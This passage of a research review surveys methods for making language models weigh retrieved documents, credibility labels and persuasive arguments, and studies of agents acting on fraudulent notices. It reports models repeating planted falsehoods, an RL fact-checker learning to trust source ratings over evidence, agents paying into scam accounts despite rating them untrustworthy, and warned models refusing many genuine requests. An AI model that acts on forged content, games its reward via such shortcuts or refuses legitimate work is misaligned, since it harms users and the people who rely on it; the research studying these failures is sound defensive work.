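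*CrAM* also beat the 13-billion-parameter model that Pan and colleagues had trained when the context contained one, two or three false passages. That comparison used F1, which measures how closely the words of a response match the right answer and so penalises the trained model's long explanations. *CrAM* was still ahead in most cases when any response containing the right answer counted as correct.

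The formula could cause trouble in ordinary use because it subtracts the lowest score, so the worst passage always gets 0 in the chosen heads, however good it is. If three sound passages score 9, 9 and 8, those heads ignore the last one. The published tests all include at least one false passage, which nearly always deserves the 0, so they don't measure what the method loses when all the search results are sound. Dividing each score by the highest one would give the passage that scored 8 a 0.89 instead of a 0.

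### Document quality in OpenDecoder

*OpenDecoder* rescales scores by that gentler division, but it combines them with fine-tuning. It applies each document's score earlier in the calculation than *CrAM* does. A head computes a match score between the current word and each earlier word, and a function called softmax then turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. The method multiplies the match scores by the document scores before this step:

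attention = softmax(S · QKᵀ / √d) V,

where QKᵀ holds the match scores, √d is a fixed scaling factor, V holds the information that the head passes on, and S holds the document scores, with 1 for the question and instructions.

Suppose two documents each have a match score of 2 after scaling, and their document scores are 1 and 0.5. The products are 2 and 1, which softmax converts into weights of 73% and 27%. A document score of 0 wouldn't remove a document, because softmax still gives some weight to a match score of 0. If a match score is negative, a low document score moves it towards 0 and so raises the document's weight. This is probably one reason the method needs training, which lets the model adapt to the changed calculation.

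The document score combines three signals. The retriever's similarity between the question and the document has the most weight. A language model's relevance score and a prediction of how well the search has gone each have half that weight.

The tests used Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, with ten documents per question. The table shows the share of exact-match answers, averaged over five question sets. Ordinary fine-tuning here means training on the same questions without document scores.

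| Method | Original search results | Half replaced with weaker documents | All irrelevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary RAG | 29.2 | 28.5 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.2 | 28.1 | 20.7 |
| RbFT | 31.3 | 28.7 | 21.9 |
| *OpenDecoder* | 32.0 | 30.8 | 23.9 |

It beats RbFT, the fine-tuning method that also trains a model to classify defective passages, by 0.7 to 2.1 points. Part of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning comes from training on weaker documents. With the original search results, feeding in the retriever's scores without that extra training raised the average F1 from 29.7 to 32.7, and the full method reached 34.9, so the document scores accounted for a little over half of the improvement.

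These results don't show that the method resists falsehood, because its signals measure relevance and the bad documents in its tests were irrelevant, not false. A forged page that matches the question well would get a high score and more attention. The researchers note that a developer could use scores for reliability or authority, but they didn't test any. The method also divides each score by the highest one, so the best document always gets 1, the same as the question, even when all ten are worthless.

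### Labels and newer models

The models that ignored labels in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. Yang, Song and colleagues (September 2026) tested 14 newer models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They let the models search the web for answers to 418 factual questions, and replaced the right answer in the results with a plausible wrong one. On average, the models repeated the wrong answer in 68.0% of cases where it appeared in their results.

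Yang and colleagues found that labelling the altered results as low in reliability slightly reduced this rate for every model they tested it on. For Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, it fell from 66.0% to 63.6%, even though the model could answer 54.9% of the questions correctly without searching. Instructing models to verify the results gave the best overall balance, reducing the repetition of false results while largely preserving accuracy when the results were correct.

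Larger models have the same weakness when there are no labels. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated the wrong answer about half the time, including on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching.

How much a credibility label should change a model's answer depends on what the label means. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) calculated this for four-option multiple-choice questions in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. Suppose a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If it names option X, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that X is correct by 3r / (1 − r). The odds stay the same if the source is right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and fall if it is right only 5% of the time.

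Guo and colleagues told two small 2026 models how often a source was right, had them answer each question 200 times, and measured the average change in log-odds. The table applies those average changes to an option that a model initially gives a 20% chance.

| Stated accuracy of the source | Bayes' rule | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4% | 76% | 53% |
| 25% | 20% | 79% | 55% |
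| 95% | 93% | 93% | 63% |

Qwen gave the excellent source almost exactly the right weight, and the terrible one nearly as much. The number had little effect on Gemma's answers in either case. Both models became less likely to choose X when the prompt said directly that a professor thought the answer was *not* X, but they failed to infer from a source's poor record that its claim deserved little or no weight.

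Describing the source in words worked better than giving a percentage. When the prompt attributed the suggestion to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average log-odds of the suggested answer rose by about 0.44 in both models, compared with 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma for a professor. Those gaps of 3.4 and 3.0 were larger than the increases of 1.5 and 0.4 from raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95%. Pan and colleagues had similarly found that three named levels usually worked better than scores from 0 to 9. But even the malicious actor made the suggested answer slightly more likely on average, as did suggestions inside a mock search result, despite an explicit warning not to trust it.

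Guo and colleagues tested only models with two to four billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. But *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that much larger models, asked to summarise two sources together, were also influenced by an unreliable source they had been told to ignore. When the reliable source was Reuters and the other was unknown, a grading model judged that the unreliable source had influenced 43.1% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 28.8% by GPT-4o and 24.0% by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

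Recent models can be sensitive to who is speaking. In MedMisBench, GPT-5.4 discounted false claims from patients far more than false claims from authorities. Models from 2025 and 2026 seem to respond to written labels without being trained to, but weakly when the label is only a rating and more strongly when it describes a kind of source found in their training data. A developer who relies on the prompt alone should therefore probably write "personal blog, no named author" rather than "credibility: 2 out of 10", though none of these studies compared the two kinds of label on the same passages.

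### When the label is wrong

A model that mostly ignores labels also loses little when they are wrong. When Yang and colleagues labelled the false search results as highly reliable, Gemma-4-31B repeated the wrong answer 68.4% of the time, up from 66.0% with no label. Correct labels helped by about the same amount.

Wrong labels do more harm when a method makes the model obey them. Suppose a scorer whose training data ended while Ruiz ran Norvane Pumps gives scores of 8 and 7 to two old profiles and 2 to the genuine announcement naming Lang. *CrAM* rescales these to 1, 0.83 and 0, so the chosen attention heads ignore the announcement completely. The model can still read it through its other heads, but those matter less for adopting an answer from a passage. If a forged press release had the highest score, it would keep its full weight while the genuine pages lost some of theirs.

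Scores based on agreement among passages can make the same error. *CrEst* (2025) estimates credibility on the assumption that credible documents resemble the others in the context. It then applies the estimates either by a method that works with closed models or by changing the model's internal activations. A single document that corrects an error in all the others would therefore score lowest, just as it would lose a majority vote.

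A scorer that gives a low label to 80% of false passages and 20% of true ones is fairly accurate, but it will still mislabel many true passages if most of the collection is true.

| Share of passages that are false | Chance that a low-labelled passage is false |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 75% | 92% |

The last two rows match the shares of false text in the tests described above, which were one passage in five in the main test of *CrAM* and three articles in four in the news questions. In a cleaner collection, where 5% of passages are false, five out of six passages labelled low would be true, so a model that had learned to dismiss every low label would reject mostly good evidence.

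Training can prepare a model for some of these errors. Pan and colleagues took their training labels from a retriever, so some passages with the needed evidence must have had low labels, and GPT-3.5 still had to write an explanation that reached the right answer. A model trained on these explanations could learn to treat a low label as a reason for doubt that good evidence can outweigh. A developer could extend this to credibility by adding false passages with high labels and true corrections with low ones, in about the proportions that the real scorer produces. The model would then learn how much to trust its labels, though it would need retraining whenever the scorer changed.

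## Training that rewards both resistance and acceptance

A developer can also train a model to weigh a claim against what it already knows. The training examples need both false claims to reject and true ones to accept. If every claim in the training data is false, the model can reach a low loss by rejecting them all regardless of content, and if every claim is true, it can do equally well by always agreeing. Training on only one kind therefore tends to produce a stubborn or gullible model.

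### Persuasion-Balanced Training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2025), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, collected their examples from arguments between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

1. Each model answers a trivia question alone. When the second model could see the first one's answer, it usually adopted it, which left nothing to argue about.
2. The models take turns. The persuader writes three replies, prompted to rely on logic, emotion or credibility. The listener writes two, prompted to be accepting or resistant. Each reply starts its own branch, so the discussion grows into a tree. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.
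3. Software scores each reply y as s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′), where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the replies that directly follow y.
4. Software compares replies to the same message. The higher-scoring reply becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair, provided that another model confirms the two answers really differ.

In one example, the question is which singer is the only one to have recorded three James Bond themes. The right answer is Shirley Bassey, but another model suggests Paul McCartney. A reply that keeps Bassey leads to two more right answers, so it scores 1 + 2 = 3, while a reply that accepts McCartney scores 0. If the model replying had started with McCartney and the other had suggested Bassey, the reply that accepts Bassey would score higher.

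Pairs that teach resistance were more common, so the researchers dropped some of them to balance the two kinds. They also trained models on only one kind of pair. They tested the models on new trivia dialogues. In half of them, the model had given the right answer and its partner proposed a wrong one, and in the other half the roles were reversed. The table shows how often the model ended with the right answer.

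| Model | Training | Partner is wrong | Partner is right | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3 | 65.6 | 45.4 |
| | Accept only | 20.9 | 62.6 | 41.7 |
| | Resist only | 64.7 | 22.4 | 43.6 |
| | Balanced | 53.0 | 59.2 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 43.2 |
| | Accept only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| | Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 37.1 |
| | Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
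| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| | Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| | Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| | Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Resist-only training lowered each model's score by 40 to 48 points when the partner was right. It didn't make the 70B model better at resisting, probably because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Accept-only training had little effect on the two smaller models. It made the 70B model about 5 points better at accepting corrections and 13 points worse at resisting errors.

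Balanced training made both Llama models better at resisting wrong challenges and at accepting corrections, although the 70B model was trained on dialogues between much smaller models. Mistral-7B lost 6.4 points on accepting corrections but gained 27.7 on resisting wrong challenges, so balanced training helps it overall if more than about 19% of challenges are wrong.

Tests that only push models towards errors would miss the damage from resist-only training. On FARM, a set of persuasive arguments for false claims, the untrained 70B model adopted 60.8% of the falsehoods. The rate was 85.8% after accept-only training, 22.7% after balanced training and 15.1% after resist-only training. But resist-only training also lowered the model's initial accuracy on a separate test, from 73.1% to 43.9%. When the researchers replied to the models' answers with "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained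 model's accuracy fell to 40.1%, while the resist-only model lost only 0.4 points and the balanced model stayed at about 73%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what makes the balanced Llama-3.1-8B change its answer. They fitted a statistical model to its decisions, using the probability Llama gave each answer, its general uncertainty, how confident each speaker sounded and whether the new answer was right. The two answer probabilities alone predicted 95.9% of the decisions, and none of the other signals was significant. Balanced training had taught Llama to choose the answer to which it gave the higher probability.

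This works for trivia, where a model can often recognise the right answer after failing to produce it. But success on trivia is no reason to expect the model to accept news that contradicts its training data, such as Lang's appointment at Norvane Pumps. The correct answers in the training dialogues also came from small models' own knowledge, so few of them were new to such models.

### Holistic DPO

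Tan and colleagues put models under longer pressure in DuET-PD, which has three rounds of argument. Each message names an option as the correct answer and supports it with an appeal to evidence, logic, experts, authority or emotion. In a comparison condition, the message only names the option. After each round, the researchers ask the original question again, but they leave this check out of the conversation history.

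Three rounds of misleading arguments cut GPT-4o's accuracy on professional-level exam questions from 55.85% to 27.32%. GPT-4o therefore kept about 49% of its right answers. The paper's discussion incorrectly gives that share as 27.32%, which is the share of all questions. On a second set of questions, where one option is the safe response to a risky situation, GPT-4o gave up 12.5% of its right answers but accepted only 26.3% of corrections.

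To build training data, the researchers ran these dialogues with Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4o mini write an ideal reply to each message, refuting misleading arguments and agreeing with corrective ones. Each round produces two DPO pairs, one that rewards the ideal reply over Llama's own and one that rewards the correct answer when the question is asked again. The "Resist" set contains only the misleading dialogues, and the "Holistic" set contains both kinds. Both sets also reward correct first answers.

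The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results on the half of the questions kept out of training. The last two columns are calculated from the formulas for d′, which measures how well a model tells true corrections from false ones, and c, which is higher for a more suspicious model. The prompt told the model to be cautious, accept correct information and avoid being swayed by incorrect information.

| Questions | Method | First answer right (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers abandoned (%) | d′ | c |
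| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam | None | 37.4 | 98.7 | 96.7 | 0.41 | −2.03 |
| | Prompt | 37.4 | 98.6 | 94.8 | 0.57 | −1.91 |
| | Resist | 36.5 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 0.44 | 1.29 |
| | Holistic | 37.5 | 89.4 | 73.5 | 0.62 | −0.94 |
| Safety | None | 72.0 | 71.7 | 94.2 | −1.00 | −1.07 |
| | Prompt | 72.0 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 0.26 | −1.01 |
| | Resist | 90.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 2.36 |
| | Holistic | 89.0 | 70.3 | 14.0 | 1.62 | 0.27 |

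On the exam questions, resist-only training hardly changed d′. Llama went from accepting nearly every argument to rejecting nearly all of them, and was no better at telling good arguments from bad ones. These values are rough, but the change in c is too large for the imprecision to matter.

Holistic DPO did much better on the safety questions. Accuracy after misleading arguments rose from 4.2% to 76.5%, while the model still accepted about 70% of corrections. About 15 of those 72 points came from the model choosing the safe option more often before it saw any argument. Perhaps it learned to prefer the safest-looking option, which would help it resist bad arguments and accept good ones without judging either.

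On the exam questions, it still gave up nearly three quarters of its right answers. Accuracy rose by 8.7 points after misleading arguments and fell by 5.8 after corrective ones, so Holistic DPO improves overall accuracy only if more than about 40% of the arguments are misleading. Llama knew little about these subjects and presumably guessed some of its right answers, so it had little knowledge to weigh against an argument.

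### Training on a model's own reasoning

Huang and colleagues applied two-sided training to documents. Their method, confidence reasoning DPO (CR-DPO), starts from the explicit prompt, in which a model writes out how it weighs a passage against its own answer. For each question, the model writes two such arguments, one for each conclusion:

| Model's own answer | Passage | Preferred reasoning | Rejected reasoning |
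| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | True | Defends the passage | Defends its own answer |
| Right | False | Defends its own answer | Defends the passage |

To get the rejected argument, the researchers tell the model that a wrong answer is right and ask it to explain why. They collect two pairs of preferred and rejected arguments for each question, using different prompts and solved examples. The training loss also includes a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred argument.

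Before CR-DPO training, Llama-3-8B recalled Richard Daley's dates as mayor of Chicago but still followed a false document. After training, it calculated that those dates span the 21 years in the question, noted that the document's claim about Philadelphia conflicts with this, and answered "Chicago".

The table gives Llama-3-8B's averages over the six question sets.

| Method | True context | False context | Average |
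| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct use | 91.8 | 10.2 | 51.0 |
| Explicit prompt, untrained | 79.5 | 27.5 | 53.5 |
| Explicit prompt with CR-DPO | 82.5 | 42.3 | 62.4 |

Training raised average accuracy by 8.9 points over the untrained prompt, with gains of 3.0 points on true passages and 14.8 on false ones. The model's closed-book accuracy is 47.4%, so its 42.3% with false passages is close to the most it could reach. But it is still 9.3 points less accurate than direct use on true passages, and the two are equally accurate overall when about 23% of passages are false.

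Training on arguments and using DPO both helped. Scores fell by 7.5 points on average when the researchers trained the model to give only its answer, and by 5.5 when they replaced DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred arguments. Training Llama on its own arguments also worked slightly better than training it on GPT-4o's. This is probably because GPT-4o's arguments use facts that Llama hasn't learned, so imitating them trains Llama to make facts up.

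CR-DPO also beat the untrained prompt on two sets that it hadn't trained on, by 5.9 points on average, but its advantage over direct use there is doubtful. On ClashEval, the two averaged 49.8 and 49.4. On FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, the trained model got 70.0% right with true passages, compared with 91.3% for direct use. It gained 26.6 points with false passages, so it is more accurate overall only when more than about 44% of passages are false. Legitimate corrections matter most on questions like these, and the model rejected many of them.

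### Rare changes of mind in reinforcement learning

DPO requires someone to mark the better response in advance, while reinforcement learning needs only a rule that scores the model's own attempts. Several recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same question several times. Training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that group.

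In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, a November 2026 study, small models trained from scratch played a puzzle in which the right moment to abandon a habit is known exactly. A key opens a chest 80% of the time. In 5% of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer always does. After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ),

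which is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The hammer works with probability π, and another try of the key works with probability 0.8(1 − π). The hammer is therefore the better choice once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, which happens after the second failure.

Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated the mixed behaviour in their training data, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning that rewarded success changed these rates to 10% and 77%, making the models better at both persisting and switching when they should.

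That changed when switches were rare in the original data. When at most one in 232 decisions after two failures was a switch, the models did not learn to switch in any of 90 training runs, and the small probability they had given the hammer fell by a quarter to a half. A group of attempts can teach switching only if at least one attempt switches and wins, and a run needed about 35 such groups for a 50% chance of success. When switches were that rare, models given four or eight times as much training learned to switch in 15 of 20 runs.

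A model makes a similar reversal when it accepts a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. If such passages are rarely right in the training set, or the model almost never follows them, rewarding right answers could make it even less likely to accept them. A developer can check for this beforehand by sampling groups of attempts and counting the groups that include an accepted true correction. Counting the groups that include a rejected false passage shows whether the model can learn resistance. The puzzle models had at most 85 million parameters, so the threshold of 35 may not apply to larger models.

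### Trusting the label in place of the evidence

A reward for a correct verdict doesn't depend on how the model reached it. Suppose a fact-checking agent trains on claims whose evidence comes with publisher ratings, and every claim with a low-rated source happens to be false. An attempt that answers "refuted" whenever the rating is low always earns the reward, while one that reads the evidence sometimes makes a mistake. Training then reinforces relying on the rating alone, and the agent will later reject a true report from an obscure site or accept a forgery with a high rating.

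In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (September 2026), Su, Yang and Zhang tested for such shortcuts by swapping the "high" and "low" labels on the evidence for 1,584 claims, keeping every text and source name the same. The model had to give a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information), its confidence, and whether to search further. The researchers hold that labels should change the confidence and the decision to search, but that the content should determine the verdict.

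Confidence and search followed that standard in 49 of 50 comparisons, but verdicts often didn't. The flip rate is the share of claims whose verdict changed with the labels, counting only claims on which the model was at least 70% confident before or after the change. On the main set of claims, it was 7.6% for Qwen3-4B and 10.5% for Qwen3-8B before training. GRPO training with a reward that ignored the labels raised the rates to 8.9% and 15.0%. Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking agent trained with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 20.3%, though the researchers ran it with their own prompt instead of its usual setup.

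One claim was that people did not practise social distancing at the funeral of John Lewis, the civil rights leader. Raising the credibility label of one Facebook post from low to high changed the trained 4B model's verdict from "supported" to "refuted", with 95% confidence both times.

Reinforcement learning may not have taught the models to equate a low rating with a false claim, even though every training claim with a low-rated source was false, as in the hypothetical case above. The whole increase for the 8B model came from changes to or from "not enough information", which doubled from 6.3% to 12.5%. Direct switches between "supported" and "refuted" fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. The 8B model may mostly have learned to withhold a verdict when the labels looked poor.

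The standard is open to question. If two sources contradict each other and the model knows nothing about the subject, the ratings may be the best evidence it has, and it is then reasonable for the model to change its verdict. Su and colleagues accept that a system with only weak sources could reasonably abstain, so they report abstentions separately. They argue that reversals are harder to excuse, because most of the 4B model's reversals came when the swap lowered every high-rated source together. But the evidence in those cases could also include medium-rated and unrated sources, whose relative weight would rise.

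Stating the standard in the prompt made results worse, raising the flip rate in 14 of 15 comparisons. For the trained 4B model, it rose from 8.9% to 20.0%. Most of the added flips were abstentions, probably because the same prompt advised the model to search again when it had only low-rated evidence.

Trust-swap augmentation, a change to the training data, worked better. Each training claim appears twice, once with its original labels and once with the labels exchanged. The correct verdict is the same both times, so the model cannot infer it from a label. On the main set, this cut the 4B model's flip rate from 8.9% to 7.8% without lowering its accuracy or making its confidence less responsive to the labels. The reduction was significant in four of six settings, and it also held when the labels were removed, a condition not included in training.

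The gains are still small. Reversals did not fall, and the claims that had flipped in nearly every earlier run still flipped. The effect on the 8B model was too small to detect. Two other mitigations changed the reward. One rewarded the model for matching its confidence and search requests to the sources' ratings, and the other for giving the correct verdict under both sets of labels. Neither reduced the 4B model's flip rate on the main set. The runs were short, with 25 training steps on 311 claims, so longer training might do more.

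### Rewarding the use of sources

Other work rewards agents for how they use their sources as well as for their final answers. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, found that right answers often rest on weak evidence. They examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao, that had passed a correctness check. In 85 of them, the cited pages traced back to too few independent origins, as when several sites reprint one press release. Another 32 ignored a conflict between sources.

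Their reward comes from a small model that works through up to six checks and stops at the first failure:

1. The main claim cites a relevant document.
2. At least two cited documents support it.
3. These documents have independent origins.
4. The answer acknowledges any disagreement among the sources.
5. It attributes each side of a disagreement to its source or, if there is none, does not overstate the agreement.
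6. If there is a disagreement, it weighs the sources' authority, dates and internal consistency.

The label y is the number of the failed check, or 7 if none fails, and the reward is (y − 1)/6. Zhao and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from fixed search results. A separate judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 512 answers before and after training. The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers that got past the fourth check rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

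This reward doesn't include correctness, so the rise doesn't show that the answers became more accurate. An answer could discuss a disagreement carefully and still choose the wrong side. The third check addresses the false majorities that defeat voting, because if the reward model recognised the copies, a forger who published the same claim on five sites would count as one origin. The reward model agreed with the reference labels on 83.9% of the researchers' test examples, but they had not written those examples to deceive it.

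*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for disclosing the source of its answer. For each search, the agent also answers the query from memory in a separate prompt, so that the two kinds of evidence appear side by side. It then declares which one it used and earns part of its reward if the final answer matches that source. With a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven question sets was 41.4%, compared with 38.6% for the best competing method. Reasoning was unsupported by the available information in about 4% of cases, compared with 16.0% for an earlier method called Search-R1. The searches used an old copy of Wikipedia with no planted falsehoods, so the agent had little chance to learn when to distrust a page.

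The order of the rewards matters too. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), an agent earns extra reward for well-cited reasoning only when its final answer is right, so good citations can't make up for a wrong answer.

### Speakers, documents and transfer

Persuasion-Balanced Training and Holistic DPO use arguments from a speaker, while CR-DPO uses documents. All three make the model choose between its own answer and a rival one, and small models can switch to the rival answer without being given an argument for it. Across the seven open models in DuET-PD, repeating the wrong option overturned 76.0% of right answers, and adding evidence overturned 74.0%. For the two OpenAI models, evidence overturned more right answers than repetition did (40.9% compared with 32.2%).

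Models also treat speakers and retrieved passages differently in other ways. As MedMisBench showed, they can discount a patient's false claims far more than an authority's. A speaker's challenge also tends to come after the model has answered, and the speaker can keep pushing. With a retrieved passage, the model usually has no earlier answer to defend unless the system first asks it to answer from memory, as CR-DPO and SOAR do. Training to please users may also make models especially likely to give in to people. Tan and colleagues suspect this because newer versions of three open models gave up more right answers on the safety questions than older versions did. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 94.2% of its right answers, while Llama-3-8B gave up 80.6%.

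The training transfers between tasks of the same kind. Models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained on trivia dialogues resisted false claims from other question sets and were more reliable partners on questions that need several steps of everyday reasoning. On those questions, an untrained 70B model paired with an 8B model averaged 78.5% accuracy when the smaller model spoke first and 73.2% when the larger one did. With a balanced 70B model, the averages were 77.7% and 78.5%.

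None of these studies trained a model on dialogues and then tested it on false documents, or the reverse. The habit of choosing the more plausible answer might well carry over, since it doesn't depend on who proposes the other answer. Training on dialogues probably wouldn't teach a model to judge sources, because the arguments in them came with no real publisher or date.

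## Checking that distrust changes what the model does

Training can improve a model's judgment of a claim, but a model that works as an agent also sends payments, fills in forms and messages people. Its judgment protects the user only if the model acts on it. Suppose a false notice gives a new bank account for Norvane Pumps, and the user asks an assistant to pay an invoice into that account. The assistant may judge that the notice is probably fraudulent and still send the money.

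### Acting on notices the model distrusts

In October 2026, Kanaan and colleagues measured how often this happens in four open models and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. In each trial, the model reads a notice and rates its credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, the user then asks for the action requested in the notice, and the model can use simulated tools to submit a form, send a payment, message contacts or add a calendar event. A trial counts as harmful only if the model makes a complete tool call containing the details that would cause the loss.

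Of the 196 false notices, 79 ask for login details or payments and resemble familiar scams. The other 117 concern logistics, such as a changed deadline, place or procedure. The genuine counterparts come with harmless requests that the model should carry out. The table shows the percentage of notices each model acted on when no defence was in place.

| Model | All false notices | False notices it rated 3 or lower | False logistics notices | False login and payment notices | Genuine notices |
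| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 63 | 93 | 48 | 96 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83 | 73 | 95 | 65 | 99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72 | 67 | 98 | 34 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29 | 27 | 48 | 0 | 89 |

The models therefore acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. In four of the models, each extra point in the credibility rating still multiplied the odds of acting by 2.3 to 16.9, but much of that link seems to come from differences between kinds of notice. Within the logistics notices, the open models' ratings had no significant relation to whether they acted. Gemini gave those notices an average rating of 1.70 and acted on nearly half of them, but it refused every login and payment scam.

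Some of these failures are debatable, since a model can't know whether a university has moved a deadline, and the user asked for the action. The scoring also doesn't distinguish a model that acts silently from one that acts and warns the user.

The user's request strongly affected what the models did. When the user only forwarded the message with the necessary details and asked the assistant to handle it as it thought best, harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, and from 67% to 27% among notices rated 3 or lower. Genuine actions fell by a similar proportion, so the models had become less active in general. Changing the notice had much less effect. When Kanaan and colleagues added spelling mistakes, generic greetings and urgent wording to 395 notices and real attacks, the average rating fell by 0.96 points and harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points.

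### Asking for a rating is itself an intervention

Kanaan and colleagues also ran the test without the rating question, and harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. Gemini went from 29% to 48%, Llama from 75% to 98% and Gemma-2-27B from 72% to 97%. The rise was 27 points for login and payment notices and 7 for logistics notices.

A test that asks for a rating first will therefore make any system that doesn't ask for one in ordinary use look better than it is. Psychologists have the same problem with people, who behave differently when someone observes them. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of numerical self-reports by language models, describes psychologists' usual remedy of comparing the measured group with an otherwise identical group that isn't measured.

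The rating probably works because the model's low score stays in the conversation and makes it less natural for the model to comply. Repeating that score to the model just before the request lowered the rate of harmful actions by a further 16 percentage points on average. On Gemma-2-9B, the reminder lowered the rate from 83% to 56%, compared with 79% under a general warning.

If the rating step helps, a developer could keep it in the finished system. On a separate set of 204 real attacks, adapted from fact-checked claims and scam text messages, it lowered the rate of harmful actions from 92.2% to 77.5% for Llama and from 93.6% to 86.8% for Gemma-2-9B. Both models carried out 97.5% of genuine requests with or without it. For these two models, the step added a turn and had no other apparent drawback, but it didn't prevent most of the harmful actions.

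### What a forewarning gains and costs

The 44-word forewarning in this study tells the model that messages about urgent deadlines, account checks or fees are a common way to commit fraud, and that it should verify such claims through an independent official channel before acting. The table compares results with and without the forewarning, and both conditions include the rating step. The last column gives the share of false notices at which the two break even.

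| Model | Harmful actions (%) | Genuine actions (%) | Break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 → 53 | 96 → 78 | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83 → 79 | 99 → 97 | 33% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 → 97 | 100 → 100 | none lost |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72 → 52 | 99 → 92 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29 → 7 | 89 → 48 | 65% |

Gemini's harmful actions fell by three quarters, but the model also no longer carried out almost half of the genuine requests it had handled before. Its d′ fell from 1.78 to 1.43 and its c rose from −0.34 to 0.76, so it had become more reluctant to act but no better at telling harmful requests from genuine ones. The change can still be worthwhile if one harmful action is as bad as ten refused genuine requests, because Gemini's break-even then falls to about 16%.

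Part of the loss may come from the test itself. The warning tells the model to verify the claim elsewhere, but none of the four tools lets it look anything up, so a model that follows the warning strictly has to refuse both the false notice and the genuine one.

With the warning, all five models' credibility ratings separated false notices from genuine ones better than before. Qwen3-14B's ratings improved too, but it still acted on 97% of the false notices. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the warning worked on every model.

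### Warnings with examples

Inoculation theory, from research on persuasion, holds that people resist misinformation better after seeing a weakened example of it. Kanaan and colleagues adapted this into prebunks, messages that combine a warning, examples of misleading text, and an explanation of what is wrong with the examples. One version used examples written as news reports. The other used notices asking the reader to act, similar to the attacks in the test.

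Neither prebunk beat the plain forewarning on any of the five models. On Gemini, the two prebunks left harmful actions at 16% and 11%, compared with 7% for the forewarning. On Llama, the forewarning did significantly better than both. The prebunks also lowered the models' ratings by more than they lowered harmful actions, while the forewarning changed ratings and actions about equally.

In the separate test of ratings alone, such examples had made Llama more suspicious but no more discriminating, and they made Gemma-2-27B less discriminating. Gemma's AUC was 0.755 without a warning, 0.816 with a bare warning, and 0.683 with a warning plus generated examples. Example stories that a judge model had rejected as implausible or unlikely to spread worked about as well as those it had accepted.

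The best evidence that worked examples help comes from an earlier, smaller study by the same group, which used 20 hand-written claims. On Gemma-2-27B, a prebunk with one worked example cut harmful actions from 77% to 23%, while the forewarning cut them to 44%. On Llama the forewarning did better, with 20% harmful actions compared with 32% for the worked example. One claim closely resembled the worked example, but no model acted on it even without a warning, so the resemblance can't explain the gain.

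### Fine-tuning against a matched control

Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B and Llama, each on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones, and trained a control version of each on genuine notices only. They repeated each training run three times and tested the models on the 204 real attacks and 203 genuine requests. Each cell gives the percentages for the untrained, control and defended models, in that order.

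| Model | Test | Harmful actions | Genuine actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rating first | 77.5 / 97.2 / 27.3 | 97.5 / 99.5 / 96.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No rating | 92.2 / 97.9 / 70.9 | 97.5 / 99.5 / 99.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Rating first | 86.8 / 98.7 / 15.5 | 97.5 / 99.3 / 83.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | No rating | 93.6 / 98.7 / 43.8 | 97.5 / 99.5 / 99.0 |

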